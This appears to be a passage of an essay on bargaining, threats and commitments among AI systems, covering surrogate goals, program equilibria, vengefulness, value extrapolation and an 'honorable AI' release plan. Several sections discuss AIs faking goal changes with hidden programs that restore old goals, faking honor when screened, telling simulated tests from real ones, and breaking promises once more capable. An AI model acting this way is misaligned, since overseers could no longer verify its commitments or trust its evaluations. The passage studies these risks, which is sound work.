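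DiGiovanni's example involves Friendly, an AI with good values, and Clippy, an AI with bad ones. Yudkowsky had suggested that two sides could each make a series of offers that are gradually worse for both, until they meet. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without this procedure, and it doesn't much mind a conflict. It also expects Friendly to demand more if the procedure removes the risk of the worst fight, so it refuses. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have done in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because fair demands are acceptable to more kinds of agents than unfair ones.

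Dai disputed Kokotajlo's premise that humans are good at resisting threats. He wrote that many people give in to empty threats of hell, film heroes regularly give in to villains, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better. They might even be worse, because future threats could be unlike anything human instincts evolved to handle.

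Kokotajlo agreed that humans are pretty bad at it, but pointed out that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai replied that today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and hand over everything.

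The kidnapping example is better evidence for the value of police forces than for the value of anger, because the people in it would give in, and they are protected by an institution that makes kidnapping unprofitable. Kokotajlo's larger claim, that humans may outperform any simple decision theory, is a conjecture, and he was not very confident of it. But if he is even partly right, a designer who discards anger and honor because they are irrational under some theory may be removing defenses that the theory can't replace.

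One of Kokotajlo's alternatives to a formal decision theory is to start with a wise and virtuous person, remove their few remaining faults, strengthen their virtues, and give them time and good tools. This is very close to value extrapolation. How well the improved person resisted threats would depend partly on whether the procedure treated stubbornness toward bullies as a fault.

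## Building commitments into AI systems

If extrapolation removes a man's temper and sense of honor, an AI acting for him could still make credible threats and promises. The most direct way is to change what the AI wants.

### Goals chosen for their effect on others

An AI usually has a reason to keep its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it will achieve more of what it wants now if it still wants the same things later. But he allows exceptions when others can see an AI's goals. For example, partners may turn down a deal if they don't trust the AI to do its part. The AI could then make honoring its earlier commitments a final goal and let the partners verify the change.

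In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested using the same method for threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes a passage in which he describes an AI that adds to its goals a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off. The AI reveals this change to an opponent, who may then decide not to attack. In the raider game, this would mean giving a weight above 0.2 to each unit the raider loses. Omohundro notes that the change is useless unless the opponent believes it is real.

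Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that keeps its old goals and only behaves vengefully may not deter opponents, because they may respond to the goals themselves. If opponents can see that the AI doesn't want revenge, they will expect it not to retaliate after a raid. An AI with no rivals has no such reason to change its goals, because it doesn't matter how others treat it.

The ability to change goals also makes reputation a weaker safeguard against cheating. A company that cheats a customer may lose its good name for years, but an AI could cheat and then win back trust by visibly changing its goals so that it dislikes cheating. Since a bad reputation would do it less harm, others have less reason to rely on its good reputation. Miller and colleagues add that people will be suspicious of an AI that doesn't make itself honest once they know it could.

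Goals that help one AI in bargaining can harm all AIs if many have them. In an example from the same paper, two agents get nothing unless they agree on how to split $100. An AI that would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such AIs get nothing. Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally with each other and accept $20 from a stubborn one. If a share *s* of agents is stubborn, those agents average 80(1 − *s*) dollars and ordinary ones average 50 − 30*s*. Stubbornness is therefore an advantage until 60% of agents have it. At that point everyone averages $32, compared with $50 if no one were stubborn, and 36% of meetings end with nothing for either side.

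A goal can also be hard to specify. An AI might give itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, but that aversion must still let it buy things from people who won't hand them over until it pays. Being unable to lie also has a drawback. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, since the AI would have announced a strong one. If destruction loses the AI 10 and a raid loses it 1, it averages −5 when it can't lie and −1 when everyone knows that it can. A goal of keeping promises avoids this problem, because the AI can still bluff about the castle.

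### What competition could do to those goals

Miller and colleagues expect these changes to go much further if many comparable AIs compete for survival. An AI could always gain a slight advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes others treat it well, and an AI that refused would fall behind. Eventually the survivors might have nearly the same goals, with each giving only a small weight to its original one.

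This thought experiment assumes that AIs can see one another's goals and that competition leaves them almost no slack. But it raises a problem for value extrapolation, because a designer could extrapolate people's values perfectly and then hand them to an executor that trades most of them away through a series of individually sensible bargains.

An AI could end up working against its original goal. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and make it binding by changing their goals so that each cares equally about both objects. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new standards, the extra thumbtacks would make up for the lost paperclips. The first AI now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, though it accepted both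 changes willingly.

It could have prevented this by accepting the first change only together with a rule against any later change that would set back its original goal. An executor could apply the same rule to the values it got from extrapolation. However, partners may trust it less if its old goals can still block changes. They also have to worry that a change is fake, because an AI would serve its old goals better by only seeming to change them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a program that later restores them.

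### Programs that read each other

Partners could worry less about an AI's motives if they could read the program that determines what it does. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz modeled this possibility as a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

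In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 3. Each player submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 2. This cooperation doesn't depend on repeated play, reputation or any feeling of loyalty.

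Comparing texts is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing but differ by one comma will both defect. A program could instead search for a proof that the other will cooperate. Programs with different texts can then cooperate, but proofs about complicated programs are hard to find.

Readable programs can enforce unfair deals as well as fair ones. In the $100 game, one player could submit a program that demands $80 and refuses everything else. If the other player sees this before committing, its best reply is to accept $20. This is another commitment race, and DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how both sides could lose it. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and by the time each can verify what the other has done, both demands are fixed. They could have promised to back down if their demands conflicted, but each might have feared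 that the other would exploit the promise by asking for more.

The program behind a language model is mostly billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from reading them what the model would do after a raid. An opponent with a copy could instead run it through thousands of simulated raids. That would probably reveal more about the model than a photograph reveals about a person, unless the model can distinguish simulated raids from real ones.

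### Making failed threats less harmful

Some threats will fail no matter how visible they are, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage. One is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the theory in a 2022 paper. In April 2026, DiGiovanni set out a research program on it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organization that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs.

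The best-known example is a surrogate goal. A designer gives an AI an extra goal that nobody otherwise cares about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten that goal instead of its original ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

Suppose an extortionist demands 4 from a barn owner and threatens to burn down the barn. If he burned it, the owner would lose 10 and the extortionist 1. The owner's AI handles such demands and gives in 70% of the time. The owner now makes the AI intensely dislike anyone knocking down a certain worthless white post, which the extortionist could do at a loss of only 0.9. The AI gives in to threats against the post exactly as often as it gave in to threats against the barn.

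| What the extortionist threatens | Owner averages | Extortionist averages |
|---|---|---|
| The barn | −5.8 | +2.5 |
| The post | −2.8 | +2.53 |

The extortionist switches to threatening the post because he loses slightly less when that threat fails. The owner still pays 2.8 on average, but he no longer loses barns. Neither side has to change its demands or agree on what is fair.

This works only if the AI really cares about the post. If the extortionist suspected that it didn't, he would go back to threatening the barn. Like the owner's temper, a surrogate goal therefore looks irrational when considered apart from its effect on opponents. An extrapolation that discarded every pointless desire would also discard the AI's desire to keep the post, which would put the barn back in danger.

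Two AIs could also agree on less harmful ways to fight. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, they negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree to fight for control without the device if talks fail, which would leave both better off than if it were used. Some human codes of honor have similarly made conflict less deadly, as with single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

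When failure is less harmful, though, bargainers may demand more. DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. A stricter version requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had known this, meets only the first condition. Researchers haven't settled which condition the other side would insist on.

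Early decisions could also rule out these schemes. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. But if a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal that might limit the fighting. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, and wants to prevent hasty commitments that would stop them from doing so.

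### The case against copying vengefulness

A vengeful AI may be hard to distinguish from a spiteful one, which wants others to lose as an end in itself. There is still little research on spite in AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay David Althaus posted in February 2026, cites a 2025 analysis by Taylor. That analysis lists spite, vengefulness and punitiveness among the traits that could lead powerful AIs to cause vast suffering, largely by starting or escalating conflicts.

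The extortionist shows how spite interferes with bargaining. Suppose he values each unit the owner loses at *w*. If *w* is above 0.1, burning the barn satisfies him more than it harms him, so he will want to burn it even after the owner has paid. The owner then has no reason to pay. The essay makes a similar point about fanatics, whose threats are easier to believe than their promises. Its example is Nazi Germany, which invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after the two signed a non-aggression pact.

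Even slight spite in the extortionist would stop the white post from working. Destroying the post leaves him 0.1 better off than burning the barn, but it doesn't hurt the owner, so he prefers to threaten the barn once *w* is above 0.01. A taste for revenge aimed only at actual raiders would avoid this, since the owner has raided nobody. But an AI could come to see anyone who refuses its demands as a wrongdoer, as fanatics often do.

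The essay's larger concern is that people who want revenge as an end in itself might one day control a powerful AI. Of the 3,082 adults recruited for its survey in six countries, 1,084 met the inclusion criteria and were included in the analysis. Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed that people should create hell if it didn't exist, said that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share who met all three conditions was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

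These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence. Respondents came from online panels, the questions were abstract, and many people answered inconsistently, so the essay used a strict measure. The survey also recorded what people said on the spot, not what they would want after long reflection.

The essay argues that a fanatic's wish to punish could survive extrapolation, or even grow, because he may deny that new facts should change his beliefs at all and may wish he were more zealous. This is a good reply to anyone who expects idealization to make everybody gentle, though it doesn't show how many people would stay vengeful. It also applies more to one person's extrapolated values than to CEV as a whole, where strong opposition from others could block the wish.

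The essay accepts that fanatics gain bargaining power from credible threats, but deterrence requires far less punishment than fanatics want. Raiders stay away if they expect a more than 40% chance of losing 10, so making them suffer forever would not deter them any further.

### An AI that keeps its word

The case for copying honor is stronger, because both sides usually gain when an AI keeps its promises. *Honorable AI*, a 2025 online post by Kaarel, describes an extreme version of this idea. Researchers would find or create an AI of roughly human intelligence that keeps its word even in extreme situations. They would then offer to set it free and let it grow more capable if it promises to prevent anyone from building other advanced AI for 1,000 years and otherwise to interfere with human life as little as possible. After the 1,000 years, it could keep half the universe and would leave the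 other half to humans.

The argument requires an AI that never lies and can turn itself into an agent that will do what it has decided to do. If such an AI prefers the deal to no deal, it commits itself so that it can truthfully say yes, and then says yes. Kaarel thinks these traits are rare but far more likely to arise than human values, since some people already have them. The AI would also need a policy of rejecting unfair deals, or kidnappers could extract promises from it.

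Kaarel calls the plan silly, and doesn't think today's companies could carry it out while racing one another. A dishonorable AI would also promise anything to get free, so researchers would have to identify honorable AIs by reading what they had written in private about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. But AIs that suspected they were being screened for honor would have a reason to fake it. Another commenter was more hopeful about testing, because researchers can run the same AI many times without it remembering earlier trials.

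The plan depends heavily on the AI's honor, as the hitchhiker's arithmetic shows. Suppose humans detect a false promise with probability *q* and otherwise set the AI free. An AI that keeps its promise gets half the universe, while one that means to cheat gets all of it with probability 1 − *q*. An AI that cares only about resources, and values them in proportion to their amount, should keep its word only if *q* is above 1/2. Humans would be trying to read an alien mind, so *q* might be much lower, in which case the AI would have to value keeping promises for their own sake.

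An AI built to keep its commitments might stop doing so after becoming far more intelligent. The commenter TsviBT suspects that the human kind of honesty is natural only for minds with very limited abilities, because a more capable mind would gain more by being honest with those who can detect lies and deceiving those who can't. TsviBT also thinks it might be right to break some promises, such as one made to trick aliens who eat babies into a deal.

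Kaarel replied that an AI might become less honest in new dealings as it grew but still keep its old promises, which is all the plan requires. The AI might not need to grow much, since a very capable human mind running 100 times faster and able to copy itself might be enough to stop other AI projects. TsviBT thought an AI would probably drop old promises too, because once it became more intelligent it would review what it had promised to aliens and go back on some of it. Kaarel then compared the commitment to taking over a family business, where a person reshapes what they care about. TsviBT found this beautiful but human, and doubted that a more competent mind would commit itself that way.

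They didn't resolve the dispute. Kaarel wasn't confident of being able to make such a promise now, even in the AI's place, and guessed that fewer than 100,000 living people could, perhaps fewer than 100.

Value extrapolation raises the same question, because people who "knew more" and "thought faster" would also have become much more intelligent. If TsviBT is right, their extrapolated selves might keep promises to those who can read them and feel free to break the rest. A designer who wants honor to survive would have to check whether wiser people keep their word instead of assuming that they do.

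### What language models do so far

Researchers have begun to test language models in the games they use with people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced emotions in models, then gave them ultimatum-game offers in which the proposer kept more than half, using every such whole-number split of pots of several sizes. Most models rejected these unfair offers more often after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do in some experiments. The paper suggests that the models may be reproducing effects described in their training data. The offers were also imaginary, so the models gave up nothing by rejecting them.

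Telling a model to be fair or greedy has uneven effects. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) ran 2,700 simulated ultimatum games with older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. It later checked some results on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, with ten games per condition. The newer models didn't all behave alike. A proposer told to be selfless should have kept at most 30% of the money, but the models didn't always do so. An opponent who knew only a model's instructions would therefore have trouble predicting its behavior.

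People seem willing to let an AI turn down unfair offers on their behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), participants found a rejection no less appropriate when a model made it on someone's behalf than when a human did.

Expressed emotion affects bargaining between models, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that anger makes their threats credible. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gave emotions to models acting as buyers and sellers and found a trade-off between reaching a deal and bargaining power. Van Kleef's experiments with students couldn't measure this trade-off because they stopped the bargaining early. *EmoDistill* (2026) points out that a model that chooses to sound angry may produce a credible rejection or just an unjustified ultimatum. It therefore trains a small model on many recorded negotiations between models to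 learn which emotion to use and how to turn it into a bargaining move. The model picks an emotion for its effect, which is closer to Côté's surface acting than to a temper.

None of these experiments tested commitment directly. A direct test would let models learn that one of them retaliates even when doing so leaves it worse off, and then measure whether the others attack it less.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could eventually help opponents tell a real disposition from a display. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the paper suggests that such representations may develop naturally because training pushes models to act like a character with human traits. A model needs some concept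 of anger to follow a story about an angry man, so finding one doesn't show that the model would retaliate. But if models also acquire something that works like a temper from human writing, developers may have to decide whether to remove a disposition they never chose to build.
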